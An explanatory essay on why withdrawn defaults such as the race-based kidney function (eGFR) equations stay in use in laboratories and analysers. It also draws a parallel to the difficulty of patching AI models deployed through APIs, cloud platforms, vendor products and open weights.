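# Why withdrawn medical defaults stay in use, and what that means for patching deployed AI

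## What it takes to withdraw a default

Doctors judge kidney function partly by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a figure for how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Software calculates it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear. In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology told US laboratories to replace the older equations immediately with a new one. Yet according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Laboratory Stewardship in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025), small blood analysers usually have older equations built into their software, such as MDRD, from 1999. Emergency departments use these machines when they cannot wait for the main laboratory, and cancer clinics may use them to decide whether a dose is safe. The nurse who loads the sample did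 not choose the equation and may not know that there are others.

A default is the equation, setting, rule or model version that applies when nobody makes a choice. Medicine has many, such as a pacemaker's factory-set pacing rate and the tests already ticked on an order form. Software has them too, including the AI model a company has built into its customer service.

People tend to leave defaults alone even when changing them takes only a mouse click. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would donate their organs. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when the form had no default. The operator of an analyser with only one equation has less choice than these respondents, because there is no other equation to select.

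A withdrawn default is one that a body with standing on the matter (a specialist society, a regulator, the manufacturer) has told people to stop using. That announcement doesn't change anything in the machine. Getting rid of the practice is called de-adoption, which Niven, Mrklas and colleagues (2015), in *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, define as discontinuing a clinical practice after adopting it. In 109 publications, they found 43 terms for the process. "Disinvest" was the most common, and only 3% of the publications used any form of "de-adopt", so a search for any single term will miss most of this literature.

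The installed base is the set of devices, software copies or model deployments already in use on the day of an announcement. A patch corrects a deployed system while it stays in service. A recall is an effort to correct, disable or remove every copy of a faulty product already in use. Legal definitions differ slightly. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) counts product corrections as recalls, whereas Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines recall as a provider's attempt to get an AI system back, take it out of service or disable it, and withdrawal as stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Under the EU definition, a company can therefore withdraw a system while every copy already sold keeps running.

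### Six steps from announcement to effect

An expert announcement takes full effect only after six steps: the user hears of it, the user accepts it, someone builds the change, the change reaches each copy, someone verifies that it did, and someone corrects the past results that still matter. A failure at any of the first five steps leaves the old default in use, while a failure at the last leaves its results uncorrected in the records.

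In *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, Scott and Glasziou (2012) describe an older model of this kind, a "leaky pipe" of seven steps from a clinician's awareness of research to a patient's adherence to treatment. They report that, on average, clinicians and patients routinely follow no more than a third of guideline recommendations. Every step in their model depends on what people think and decide. A software default also has to pass through a programmer's queue and an update mechanism, so building and delivery are separate steps here.

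Small losses multiply along such a chain. If 90% of sites got through each step, and the steps were independent, 53% would get through all six. If 80% got through each step, only 26% would get through all six. Real steps are surely not independent, since a laboratory that hears about a change late probably also builds it late, so this calculation is not a forecast.

Some laboratories may not hear about the change. Societies announce changes in journals and to their own members, and the owner of a small analyser may not read those journals or belong to the society. Doctors also have to be told. In April 2026, more than four years after the task force's recommendation, the National Kidney Foundation of Michigan (2026) was offering laboratories a template letter to tell doctors about the switch, with a blank for the date. Miller, Kaufman and colleagues (2022), in *National Kidney Foundation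 Laboratory Engagement Working Group Recommendations*, want laboratories to inform pharmacists, dietitians, transplant services and trial programmes too, and to reassure patients that a changed number does not mean their kidneys have changed.

Users may know that a default has been withdrawn and still not accept the change. Norton and Chambers (2020), in *Unpacking the complexities of de-implementing inappropriate health interventions*, point to fear of malpractice suits and the discomfort of admitting that one has been giving patients something useless. Prusaczyk, Swindle and Curran (2020), in *Defining and conceptualizing outcomes for de-implementation*, give the example of a rural hospital that must perform a certain number of heart catheterisations to pay for the equipment and staff, and so has a strong reason to keep performing unnecessary ones. Sometimes the user understands the new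 advice but believes it is wrong.

The next step is to reprogram the calculation, which is a modest job for a laboratory that calculates eGFR in its own computer system. The National Kidney Foundation's *Example request or ticket to the information technology (IT) team* supplies the formula to paste into a request. Miller and colleagues call the reprogramming "relatively simple" for laboratories that already use the 2009 equation, since only the coefficients change. Even so, each laboratory must put in its own request, merge two result names into one, and test the calculation at the creatinine values where the formula switches from one branch to another. Hundreds of laboratories do this separately, and each request has to wait its turn behind other work. If the equation is built into a sealed instrument, the laboratory may be unable to make the change itself, because only the manufacturer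 can change the software.

Delivering a correction to each copy is hard because the devices already in use differ. *The diagnostic tests*, a comparison of portable creatinine devices by NICE, the body that evaluates tests and treatments for England's health service, lists five equations for one handheld meter but only MDRD for a table-top analyser, the Piccolo Xpress. The comparison predates the 2021 equation, so it doesn't show what the machines run today, but it does show how much installed devices can vary. One owner might change a menu setting, while another would need new software or a new machine. A finished correction may also fail to reach a device that has no connection, or whose maker has lost track of who has it.

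People often skip verification, and half-finished changes make it harder. The old equations contained a term for race, and some laboratories simply deleted that term instead of adopting the new equation. Slides from a laboratory network, NorDx's *Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Changes* (2025), describe its calculation until 24 June 2025 as MDRD with race removed. A doctor who saw no mention of race on the report could easily have assumed that the laboratory had switched. The Washington State Department of Health warns against this inference and accepts only one proof, the code 98979-8 attached to the result. (Such a code is a version identifier, meaning that it shows exactly which equation, library or model produced a result.) The College of American Pathologists' *CAP Recommendations to Aid in Adoption of New eGFR Equation* urges every laboratory to switch, but the college's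 accreditation programme does not require any particular equation. It does require laboratories to review their calculations every two years, but under these rules a laboratory can pass if it computes the wrong equation correctly.

The last step is dealing with past results, and often nobody is responsible for them. Miller and colleagues tell laboratories to keep new values off the trend line of old ones, so that a change of formula does not look like a change in the patient. They also discourage reporting both values side by side to give doctors a new baseline, because two numbers may confuse and because doing so prolongs the use of the old equation. These reasons are sensible, but separating old results does not correct them, and a diagnosis or drug dose based on an old number stays in the chart until somebody thinks to review it.

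### Evidence, advice and products

How far along the chain a withdrawal reaches depends on what is being withdrawn. A journal that retracts a paper withdraws evidence. It can mark the paper, but it has no list of the hospitals that based a protocol on it. A committee that revises a guideline withdraws advice, and it too reaches only those who follow its updates. A manufacturer that recalls a device withdraws a product, and it usually has sales records it can use to trace buyers.

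Only the recall comes with a routine for checking whether it worked. No journal counts the wards that failed to respond to a retraction. A recall strategy sets how far down the distribution chain the recall must go, according to the *Investigations Operations Manual* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guide for inspectors. Federal rules, as published by FindLaw, provide for "effectiveness checks" to verify that everyone who received the product, down to that level, got the notice and took appropriate action. Under the companion rule on status reports, as published by CustomsMobile, the firm is asked how many recipients did not respond and how many products were returned or corrected. However, the FDA's *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness* says that a firm may be unable to check a recall that extends to individual consumers.

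Some cases suggest that only removing a product works. Niven and colleagues gathered 39 studies of what happened after a practice lost its support, nine of which examined a drug's removal from the market. Use fell in all nine, as expected once pharmacies could no longer supply the drug. One of those drugs was the obesity drug fenfluramine. Reports of harm had not changed how doctors prescribed it, but the market withdrawal did. Doctors kept prescribing cisapride, a stomach drug, after the FDA gave it a boxed warning. "Do not do" advice from NICE on caesareans for women with hepatitis, and on certain fertility procedures, had no detectable effect either.

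In another 26 studies from the same collection, nobody had organised any effort to change practice beyond publishing the evidence or the warning, yet use still fell in 23 of them. Prescriptions for hormone replacement therapy dropped quickly after a large trial showed harm. Niven (2015), in *The De-adoption of Low-value Clinical Practices in Adult Critical Care Medicine*, nonetheless calls waiting for research to spread the most common approach to de-adoption and the least successful. Both findings can hold because use can fall without stopping. After a trial found that artery-opening procedures did little for stable chest pain, doctors performed fewer of them, but a considerable number of patients with stable chest pain still got one.

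Another reason 23 out of 26 may well be too optimistic for defaults is that the 39 studies covered practices that a clinician decides to use, and can decide not to use on the next patient. All but one of these practices were treatments, and the exception was a catheter for monitoring the heart. None was a number that software produces without anyone asking for a particular formula.

### Counting what has stopped

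Adoption is comparatively easy to count because it leaves a trace. The Washington State Department of Health (2025) estimates that over 65% of US laboratories have adopted the 2021 equation, but we can't tell from that figure how many copies of the old equation are still in use. A hospital that has converted its main laboratory counts as an adopter even if it forgot to update the analyser in its emergency department. Measuring de-adoption requires counting every remaining copy, including those whose owners do not answer surveys.

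The target also differs. Norton and Chambers distinguish removing a practice, replacing it, reducing how often or how intensively clinicians use it, and restricting it to certain patients or settings. Zero use is the right target for a removal but not for a restriction, since some patients should still get the treatment. They also warn that stopping too quickly or too slowly can do harm.

Prusaczyk and colleagues add that researchers should ask separately what people think of the practice and what they think of stopping it. Clinicians may find twelve-step programmes unacceptable for opioid addiction and still object to ending referrals to them when they have nothing better to offer. Others would gladly stop a practice but cannot, because a billing rule or quality target requires it. A practice can also return after it has stopped, so measuring its use once is not enough. Only two of the 109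 publications that Niven and colleagues reviewed discussed how to prevent a practice from returning.

Adopting a practice may change care more than withdrawing it, even when both are judged by the same measure. Niven found that blood-sugar control in US intensive care units changed notably after a trial favoured tight control, but changed less after a more rigorous trial showed that tight control did harm.

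### How an AI model reaches its users

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, with software that uses them to turn an input (a question, a scanned letter, a piece of code) into an output. Developers produce the numbers by training, which automatically adjusts them using enormous amounts of text and other data. A new version usually has a new set of numbers. Miller and colleagues could print a table of how far the old and new kidney equations diverge at a given age and creatinine level, but nobody can do this for two versions of a language model, because the possible inputs are endless.

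Models reach people by four main routes, and the person able to carry out a patch is a different one on each.

The developer may keep the model file on computers it controls and let customers send requests over the internet, through a chat window or an API (a connection between programs). Customers can set their software to use a pinned version, which is a dated release, or an alias, which the developer may point at something newer. Delivering a change to every copy is easy, as it never is for laboratory analysers, because one company controls all the copies. However, the customer's own software may not work after the change.

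Cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also resell models from several developers. When a customer buys a model this way, the contract and notices come from the platform, which may keep its own timetable, so the developer's announcement has to pass through one more organisation.

Often the model is built into a vendor's product. A doctor who uses a program to draft clinic letters may not know which company's model writes them, let alone which version. News of a withdrawal goes to the vendor, which decides when to act on it. This route is the closest parallel to the analyser in the emergency department, because the person who relies on the output did not choose what produces it and cannot change it.

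Finally, some developers publish open weights, which anyone can download, copy and run. Many users then train the model further on their own material to produce a fine-tune, as a hospital group might with its discharge letters. The manufacturer of an analyser normally knows who bought it, but the publisher of open weights may have no list of who holds a copy, and it cannot change the copies that others run. A corrected base model also does not repair fine-tunes already made from the faulty one; their makers have to repeat the training or find some other fix. The routes can also combine. A vendor can use a cloud platform to rent a fine-tune that a third company made from downloaded weights, and the doctor who uses the vendor's product may never have heard of the developer who announces the fault.

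## A kidney equation built into laboratory software

Switching from the older eGFR equations to the 2021 one should have been easy. The new equation uses only a creatinine result, an age and a sex, which laboratories already have. It is free to use, and the main American kidney and laboratory societies backed it. So where the switch was slow, cost and opposition can explain only part of the delay.

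### What the formula does with a blood test

Measuring kidney filtration directly means injecting a marker substance and tracking how fast the body clears it. That is too much work for a routine visit, so laboratories estimate filtration from creatinine, which muscle makes constantly. A high level in the blood usually means the kidneys are filtering slowly, but it can also mean the patient has large muscles. The equation partly corrects for this by using age and sex. The result is given in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) lists the usual cut-offs. A result under 60 for three months means chronic kidney disease, one under 30 calls for a kidney specialist, and at 20 a patient can join the waiting list for a transplant.

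A research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published its first equation in 2009. The US government's kidney research institute, NIDDK, keeps it online for people who need to interpret old results, and NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference* gives it as:

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

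Scr is the creatinine level in mg/dL. κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. "Min" takes the smaller number in its bracket and "max" the larger, so one of the two creatinine terms always equals 1. The estimate falls as creatinine rises, gently below κ and steeply above it.

The last term was the controversial one. In the data behind the formula, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured filtration, so the equation raised a Black patient's result by 15.9%. Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for anything in the body, and that the higher figure delayed diagnosis and treatment for Black patients. The 2021 equation comes from the same development data, refitted without race. NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults* gives it as:

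eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

κ stays the same, while α becomes −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. Every other coefficient has shifted a little too, so this is not the 2009 equation with the last term crossed out.

Suppose a 50-year-old man has a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL. Dividing by 0.9 gives 4, so the "min" term is 1 and drops out. The 2009 equation gives 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^50, or 141 × 0.1871 × 0.7038, which is 18.6. If the laboratory has recorded him as Black, it multiplies this by 1.159 and reports 21.5. The 2021 equation gives 142 × 0.1895 × 0.7327, or 19.7, whatever his race. Under the old equation, he could therefore start collecting waiting time for a kidney if the form listed him as white, but not if it listed him as Black.

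The table also includes the 2006 version of the MDRD equation, which many laboratories used, with its race multiplier of 1.212. The last column shows the creatinine level at which a 50-year-old man's eGFR falls to 20.

| Equation | eGFR at creatinine 3.6 | Creatinine at which eGFR reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| MDRD, race term deleted | 18.0 | 3.29 |
| 2009 CKD-EPI, not recorded as Black | 18.6 | 3.39 |
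| 2021 CKD-EPI, everyone | 19.7 | 3.56 |
| 2009 CKD-EPI, recorded as Black | 21.5 | 3.83 |
| MDRD, recorded as Black | 21.9 | 3.89 |

The threshold changed for everybody, and it is now 3.56 for both Black and white men. Black men therefore qualify earlier than before (their threshold was 3.83) and white men later (theirs was 3.39). According to NIDDK, the 2021 equation overestimates filtration by about 4% in people who are not Black and underestimates it by about 4% in Black people. Williams, who wants to keep race in the calculation, objects to these errors. He points out that in the developers' tests, the typical error for Black patients went from 3.7 units too high to 3.6 too low, while for everyone else it went from 0.5 too high to 3.9 too high.

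*Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* (Walther, Winkelmayer and Navaneethan, 2022) applied both CKD-EPI equations to national health survey data and estimated that switching to the new one puts 5.5 million US adults in a different disease stage. About 1.0 million, all of them Black, move to a more severe stage, and 4.5 million, none of them Black, move to a milder one. European kidney experts rejected the new equation, but the task force's choice became the standard in the United States, where it still had to be added to laboratory software.

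### From the task force to the result slip

The task force considered 26 ways of estimating filtration, narrowed them to five and published its choice on 23 September 2021, according to Charles, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. The first practical step was to get a new code from LOINC, the shared list that laboratories and hospital record systems use to label each kind of result. A new code normally takes at least six months to obtain, but the kidney foundation and its laboratory partners got theirs in a few days.

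The Washington State Department of Health accepts the code 98979-8, which identifies the equation's version, as proof that a laboratory has switched equations. A hospital's data staff can search its records for eGFR results that lack this code. The method depends on each laboratory changing the code and the formula together.

The foundation also updated its own online calculator and phone app straight away, because it controlled both and had nobody else to persuade. Everyone else had to wait for instructions and then for a programmer to make the change. Detailed guidance for laboratories appeared in December 2021, and the leaders of the US laboratory societies endorsed the equation on 31 January 2022, in the National Kidney Foundation's *U.S. Pathology and Laboratory Society Leadership Endorses Use of the CKD-EPI 2021* (2022).

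The programming task looks small. The National Kidney Foundation's sample request has the programmer write four branches (a low and a high creatinine range for each sex) and place the result next to the creatinine. In the request's test cases, an 18-year-old man should score 127 at a creatinine of 0.90 and 125 at 0.91, and a patient under 18 should get no result.

Laboratories also have to make decisions unrelated to race, such as which sex the software should use when a patient's sex at birth and legal sex differ. The foundation suggests that the laboratory could leave the result blank and refer the doctor to an online calculator, or report both a male and a female value, but the laboratory director has to agree on an answer with doctors and programmers first. The format of the report may change as well. Miller and colleagues note that the MDRD equation was never meant to give exact figures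 above 60, so many reports printed ">60". The template letter from the National Kidney Foundation of Michigan says that doctors will get an exact number, such as 58 instead of "<60". Any program that reads the old format has to be able to read the new one.

Jonathan Genzen, the pathologist who led the College of American Pathologists' surveys on the switch, described the other causes of delay to Bonislawski (2022), in *CAP Survey Sees Labs Aware of New Kidney Function Equations*. Each laboratory has to validate the calculation in its own systems and in the hospital's patient records. Many hospitals also want a medical board to approve the change and someone to explain it to the doctors. A large reference laboratory, which tests samples for other laboratories, also has to give those customers time to update their own systems.

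Genzen is chief medical officer of ARUP Laboratories, a reference laboratory in Utah. ARUP adopted the equation in August 2022, eleven months after the task force reported, and neither ignorance nor reluctance can explain the delay.

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs nearly 1,300 health facilities, was quicker. Its Pittsburgh centre switched within 30 days of the equation's publication, and headquarters ordered all of its laboratories to follow by 1 April 2022, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023). Most of the laboratories reported that they had switched. The VA had to do the same programming and validation as everyone else, but it could set a date for laboratories it owned. Its researchers had also helped lead the task force, so it had a head start in hearing of the change and accepting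 it.

### Counting laboratories and counting tests

American laboratories were using a mixture of formulas long before anyone withdrew the race-based ones. Miller and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 6,200 laboratories by the College of American Pathologists, in which 92% reported an eGFR. Of those, 43% used the 2006 version of MDRD and only 34% used the CKD-EPI equation, published ten years earlier. The remaining 23% used an equation that was incorrect for their own measurements. Manufacturers had recalibrated their creatinine tests to a common standard, and researchers had re-expressed MDRD to match in 2006, but these laboratories were still putting the new measurements into formulas designed for the old ones. I think this is the most worrying number in the story, though it has attracted little attention, because almost a quarter of laboratories had not made the correction after thirteen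 years, even with no controversy about race or anything else to slow them.

In March 2022 the college sent a questionnaire about the 2021 equation to the 6,317 laboratories in its general chemistry proficiency programme, which checks their accuracy. Robeznieks reports in *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* that 68% of them answered. Of those, 76.9% knew of the new equations and 30.3% had switched. Six months after the announcement, then, about 47% of respondents knew of the new equations but still used a different one.

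Of the laboratories that had not switched, 21.6% planned to do so before July 2022 and another 10.7% by the end of that year. More than half did not know when they would switch. If every laboratory that planned to switch in 2022 had done so, adoption would have reached about 53% by the end of the year.

The follow-up survey found higher adoption, 65.8% according to Charles and colleagues. Genzen, Souers and colleagues published it in October 2023 as *An Update on Reported Adoption of 2021 CKD-EPI Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. Genzen had planned to repeat the survey in March 2023, so the figure probably describes that spring, about eighteen months after the task force's report. Some of the undecided laboratories must also have switched, unless a different mix of laboratories answered. Washington State's "over 65%", from late 2025, looks like the same figure repeated, and if so it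 doesn't measure progress since 2023.

Both surveys probably overstate how widely US laboratories use the equation. Many of the laboratories in the 2022 survey were large or hospital-based, and Genzen estimated that it covered only about 11% of eligible US laboratories. Small laboratories, including those in doctors' offices, were under-represented, and those that answered were less likely to know of the equation or use it.

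Counting tests instead of laboratories would probably be more accurate, because large laboratories switched sooner than small ones. When a national chain switches, results change for patients across the country, compared with perhaps a few dozen results a week at a rural clinic.

Counting tests gives a better idea of how many patients get a result from the new formula, but counting laboratories shows how much work is left, because each remaining laboratory has to switch separately. In an undated letter, the National Kidney Foundation says that large laboratories and academic centres have made progress and asks community, regional and doctors' office laboratories to follow.

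### Where the older formulas remain

Many of the laboratories that only deleted the race term, as NorDx did, made the change before the 2021 equation existed. Clinical Laboratory News reports that this led to inconsistent estimates between institutions. When the developers of the 2021 equation tested the 2009 formula without its race term, the formula underestimated Black participants' filtration by 7.1 units, about twice the error of the new equation.

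An estimate that is too low can also do harm. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that it might lead to earlier treatment for kidney disease, but warn that doctors could also cut the dose of a cancer drug or an antibiotic unnecessarily. A laboratory that has deleted the race term may well believe it has fixed the problem, and nobody will be prompted to complain by a mention of race in its reports.

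Small analysers with a built-in equation are harder to fix. Their creatinine measurements may still be good, since only the equation applied to them is out of date. If the analyser sends its results to a laboratory computer, the laboratory may be able to hide the built-in eGFR and calculate a new one there. A clinic that reads the eGFR off the screen or a paper slip has no later step where software could recalculate it.

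The difference can change a diagnosis. In Miller and colleagues' published comparison, a 50-year-old woman who is not Black and has a creatinine of 1.0 scores 59 on MDRD and 69 on the 2021 equation. An emergency department with an old analyser could put her below the threshold for kidney disease in the morning, and the main laboratory could put her well above it that afternoon. Her doctor might reasonably conclude that her kidneys had recovered, even though her creatinine had not changed.

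An even older formula, the Cockcroft-Gault equation, remains in use for drug dosing. It dates from the 1970s and has no race term. It estimates creatinine clearance, a related measure of kidney function, as (140 − age) × weight in kilograms ÷ (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the equation's developers used data from 249 people and creatinine tests that predate the common standard. Nobody can properly recalibrate the equation now because, as *The Glomerular Filtration Rate* explains, the original test method is no longer used and no samples survive for comparison.

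Pharmacists had a sensible reason to keep using Cockcroft-Gault. Many of the studies that established how the body handles a drug had sorted patients by that formula, so dosing instructions often set their cut-offs on its scale. If the man with a creatinine of 3.6 weighs 80 kg and is 180 cm tall, Cockcroft-Gault gives him 27.8 mL per minute. The 2021 equation gives 19.7, or 22.8 after adjustment from the standard body surface area to his own, about 2.0 square metres. If a label called for a lower dose below 25, he would get the full dose under Cockcroft-Gault and the reduced dose under the 2021 equation.

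Changing the formula without reviewing the cut-offs could therefore introduce new errors, and the cut-offs appear in the instructions for many drugs. The Washington State Department of Health reports that the pharmacy profession has nonetheless begun to move to the 2021 equation, with the adjustment for body size, and advises laboratories to help by completing their own switch first. The older formulas also remain in textbooks and web pages, and so in the text used to train language models.

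### Giving back lost waiting time

Changing a formula does not help patients whom the old one has already delayed. At a creatinine of 3.56, the 2021 equation gives the 50-year-old man a result of 20, but the 2009 equation would have given him 21.8 if his laboratory recorded him as Black. Kidney function can decline slowly, so he might take a year or more to lose those last 1.8 units, and that time would not count toward his place in the queue.

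The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US waiting list, dealt with future patients first. Its board voted in June 2022 to ban race-based formulas from transplant decisions, and the ban took effect on 27 July, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Transplant programmes had to comply whatever equation the local laboratory printed on its reports. But candidates already on the list had no way to recover the waiting time they had lost, as OPTN acknowledged in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*.

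In December 2022 the board unanimously ordered a correction. Kidney programmes had a year from 5 January 2023 to determine whether the new equation would have qualified each Black candidate on their waiting lists sooner. According to List and colleagues, programmes also had to tell registered candidates about the review, apply for the extra waiting time, write again to tell candidates whether they qualified, and finally attest to the network that they had complied. Patients therefore did not have to discover the error themselves, and the network would know which programmes had not reported back.

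By 5 July 2023, halfway through that year, only 12 of 232 active programmes had attested that they were finished, but OPTN had already recorded 6,103 completed corrections. Of the candidates who had gained waiting time, 491 had received a kidney from a deceased donor and 15 from a living one.

By June 2025, 21,119 people had had their waiting times corrected. HCPLive (2026) reports a median gain of 1.7 years. The middle half gained between 0.9 and 3.0 years, the largest gain was 21.2 years, and the total was 51,061 years, or about 2.4 per person. One recipient, Craig Merritt, learned in 2023 that he would be credited with four years and received a transplant days later, according to the American Kidney Fund's *Removing race kidney tests increases Black patient transplants*.

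The figures come from a study of 181,314 candidates by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* reports that the study also linked the policy to a higher transplant rate among Black patients. The study had no randomised comparison, so other changes in the same years could have contributed. Still, one would expect some effect, because waiting time helps to decide who gets the next kidney and the correction changed the order of the queue, although it could not increase the supply of kidneys.

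Programmes also needed old laboratory results to show when a patient would have crossed the threshold. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reviewed the records of 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre in April 2024. Of these, 109 had gained waiting time, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. The other 104 (38%) gained none because the centre did not have the laboratory records it needed.

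## When experts disagree about the replacement

In 2023, a laboratory in Ohio and one in Belgium could both have been using the 2009 CKD-EPI equation without its race term. The Belgian laboratory would have been following its European federation's advice, while the Ohio laboratory would not yet have adopted the 2021 equation, as its national societies wanted. A count of laboratories that have adopted the 2021 equation would exclude both, although only the Ohio laboratory would have been behind.

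### Why Europe kept the 2009 equation

Gansevoort, Anders and colleagues (2022), in *What should European nephrology do with the new CKD-EPI equation?*, advised European kidney doctors not to adopt the 2021 equation for now. Delanaye, Schaeffner and colleagues (2022), in *The new, race-free, Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Consortium (CKD-EPI) equation*, took the same position on behalf of the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine, telling laboratories to keep the 2009 equation and leave out race.

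They objected mainly to the 2021 equation's accuracy. The European Kidney Function Consortium had tested three equations on 13,856 people whose kidney filtration had been measured directly. In white Europeans, the 2021 equation overestimated filtration by 6.0 units on average and the 2009 equation by 3.0. The consortium's own equation, EKFC, underestimated it by 0.3.

EKFC compares a patient's creatinine with Q, the median level in healthy people of the same sex in the same population. For white European adults over 25, Q is 0.90 mg/dL for men and 0.70 for women. For a patient over 40 whose creatinine is above Q, the formula is:

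eGFR = 107.3 × (Scr/Q)^−1.132 × 0.990^(age − 40)

When creatinine is below Q, its exponent becomes −0.322. A region can calculate its own Q from hospital records. The consortium has also published separate Q values for Black Europeans, so a laboratory that wants to keep race out of EKFC has to choose a common value for all races.

The last column of this table applies each equation to a white 75-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL.

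| Equation | Average error in white Europeans | eGFR of the 75-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 CKD-EPI | +6.0 | 63.1 |
| 2009 CKD-EPI without race | +3.0 | 58.8 |
| EKFC | −0.3 | 54.5 |

Only the 2021 equation puts him above 60, the cut-off for chronic kidney disease. In the records of 1.6 million Stockholm adults, switching from the 2009 to the 2021 equation cut the share below 60 from 5.1% to 3.8%. The drop was largest among people over 65 and people with diabetes or heart disease, the patients doctors worry about most. At a Romanian hospital, Preda, Oprea and colleagues (2025) found in *When equations disagree* that the 2021 equation put 27% of men over 65 in the healthiest filtration category, compared with 16% under the 2009 equation and 2% under EKFC.

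The figure of 6.0 needs some caution because the consortium that ran the test also developed the winning equation. Gansevoort and colleagues acknowledge that an equation performs best on the kind of data it was developed from. They add that the American and European groups mostly measured "true" filtration by different techniques, which nobody has properly checked against each other. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* found that most equations underestimated filtration overall in an English cohort with moderate kidney disease.

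*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that the 2009 and 2021 equations agreed almost perfectly on which of 21,617 Amsterdam adults from six ethnic groups had kidney disease. However, none of the participants were over 70, and the equations differ most in older people.

The Europeans had a second objection, which doesn't depend on the size of the error. Most European laboratories had never used the race term, so they didn't have the problem the new equation was meant to solve. In the United States, deleting the term from the 2009 formula makes Black patients' results too low. But according to Delanaye and colleagues, the 2009 equation works better without the term for Black people in Europe, Africa and Brazil. According to a safety alert from the UK Kidney Association (UKKA, 2023), NICE had recommended this version in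 August 2021, a month before the American task force reported. The formula withdrawn as the default in the United States is therefore the default that NICE recommends.

Gansevoort and colleagues took the case for following the Americans seriously. Using different equations in Europe and the United States would make disease rates hard to compare, and a patient might qualify for a drug trial in Boston but not in Groningen. They also complained that the American societies had made the change without consulting anyone abroad, and said that Europe was not to blame for the mismatch.

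The international guideline did not settle the matter, because both sides can comply with it. KDIGO's *Clinical Practice Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024) recommends using a validated equation, keeping to the same one across as large a region as possible, and avoiding race. Alberta used the European arrangement, the 2009 formula with every patient treated as white, until Alberta Precision Laboratories' *Estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) calculation update for adult patients* (2026) announced a move to the 2021 equation on 20 January 2026. The province's kidney network supported the change.

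### What European laboratories did

An upgrade can evidently spread to places where the experts don't want it. Cavalier, Makris and colleagues surveyed European laboratories in November 2022 for *Assessing the status of European laboratories in evaluating biomarkers*. They found that 53.4% used the 2009 equation, 20.1% already used the 2021 equation, and three laboratories used EKFC. The two European societies had advised against the 2021 equation only in the second half of that year, so many of the laboratories using it had probably switched before they could have read the advice. Cavalier and colleagues call the switch a logical progression for a laboratory that already used the 2009 version.

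EFLM has since moved towards the EKFC equation, which its kidney committee's *Recommendations for European laboratories based on the KDIGO 2024 Clinical Practice Guideline* (2024) describes as particularly suited to European populations. But according to *Prevalence of Hyperkalemia in a Contemporary European Cohort* (Villalvazo, Molinero-Casares and colleagues, 2026), the 2009 equation was still the usual one in most of Europe in 2026.

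One reason to hesitate over switching to EKFC is that it would flag more people as possibly having kidney disease. Villalvazo, Molinero-Casares and Ortiz (2025), in *Impact of switching from the CKD-EPI2009 to the EKFC equation*, recalculated results for 216,637 adults in Madrid. The share with an eGFR in the range for kidney disease rose from 9.6% to 13.4% overall, and from 25.6% to 36.3% among people aged 65 or over. They estimated that the region would need five to nine more full-time kidney specialists in the first year. Of the newly flagged patients who had a urine albumin test, 75% had a normal or nearly normal result, so it isn't obvious how many of them would benefit from the diagnosis. In Stockholm data, Russel (2025) reports that EKFC would make 22% more people eligible for referral to a specialist.

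### The American argument over race

Williams objects to the 2021 equation for a different reason. He wants separate equations for Black patients and everyone else because this would give the smallest average error in both groups. He thinks equal treatment means treating patients alike when their expected kidney function is the same, and two people with the same creatinine may not have the same kidney function. He grants that race is an imperfect measure but says age is too, and argues that both biological and social variables can improve a prediction.

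He also defends the usual explanation, that Black Americans have more muscle on average and so make more creatinine. Dialysis removes about 40% more creatinine a week from Black men than from white men of the same age and weight on the same dose. A French study that measured muscle on CT scans found that it explained almost all of the difference in creatinine between Black and white participants. An American study still found a difference after adjusting for muscle mass, but Williams attributes this to a crude method of estimating muscle. Gansevoort and colleagues cite a separate doubt, about the old coefficient. Most of the Black participants in the data behind it came from a single study and may not have been typical of Black Americans, let alone Black people elsewhere.

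According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force worked for ten months and judged each option on six attributes. These included agreement with measured filtration, consequences for care, the diversity of the population used to develop the equation, and patient-centredness. The task force did not claim that its choice was the most accurate for everybody. A position statement from the laboratory association AAB describes the aim as an approach that "balanced social justice with scientific rigor". The equation's developers also thought the loss of accuracy was too small to matter to an individual, because more than one estimate in ten is already wrong by over 30%.

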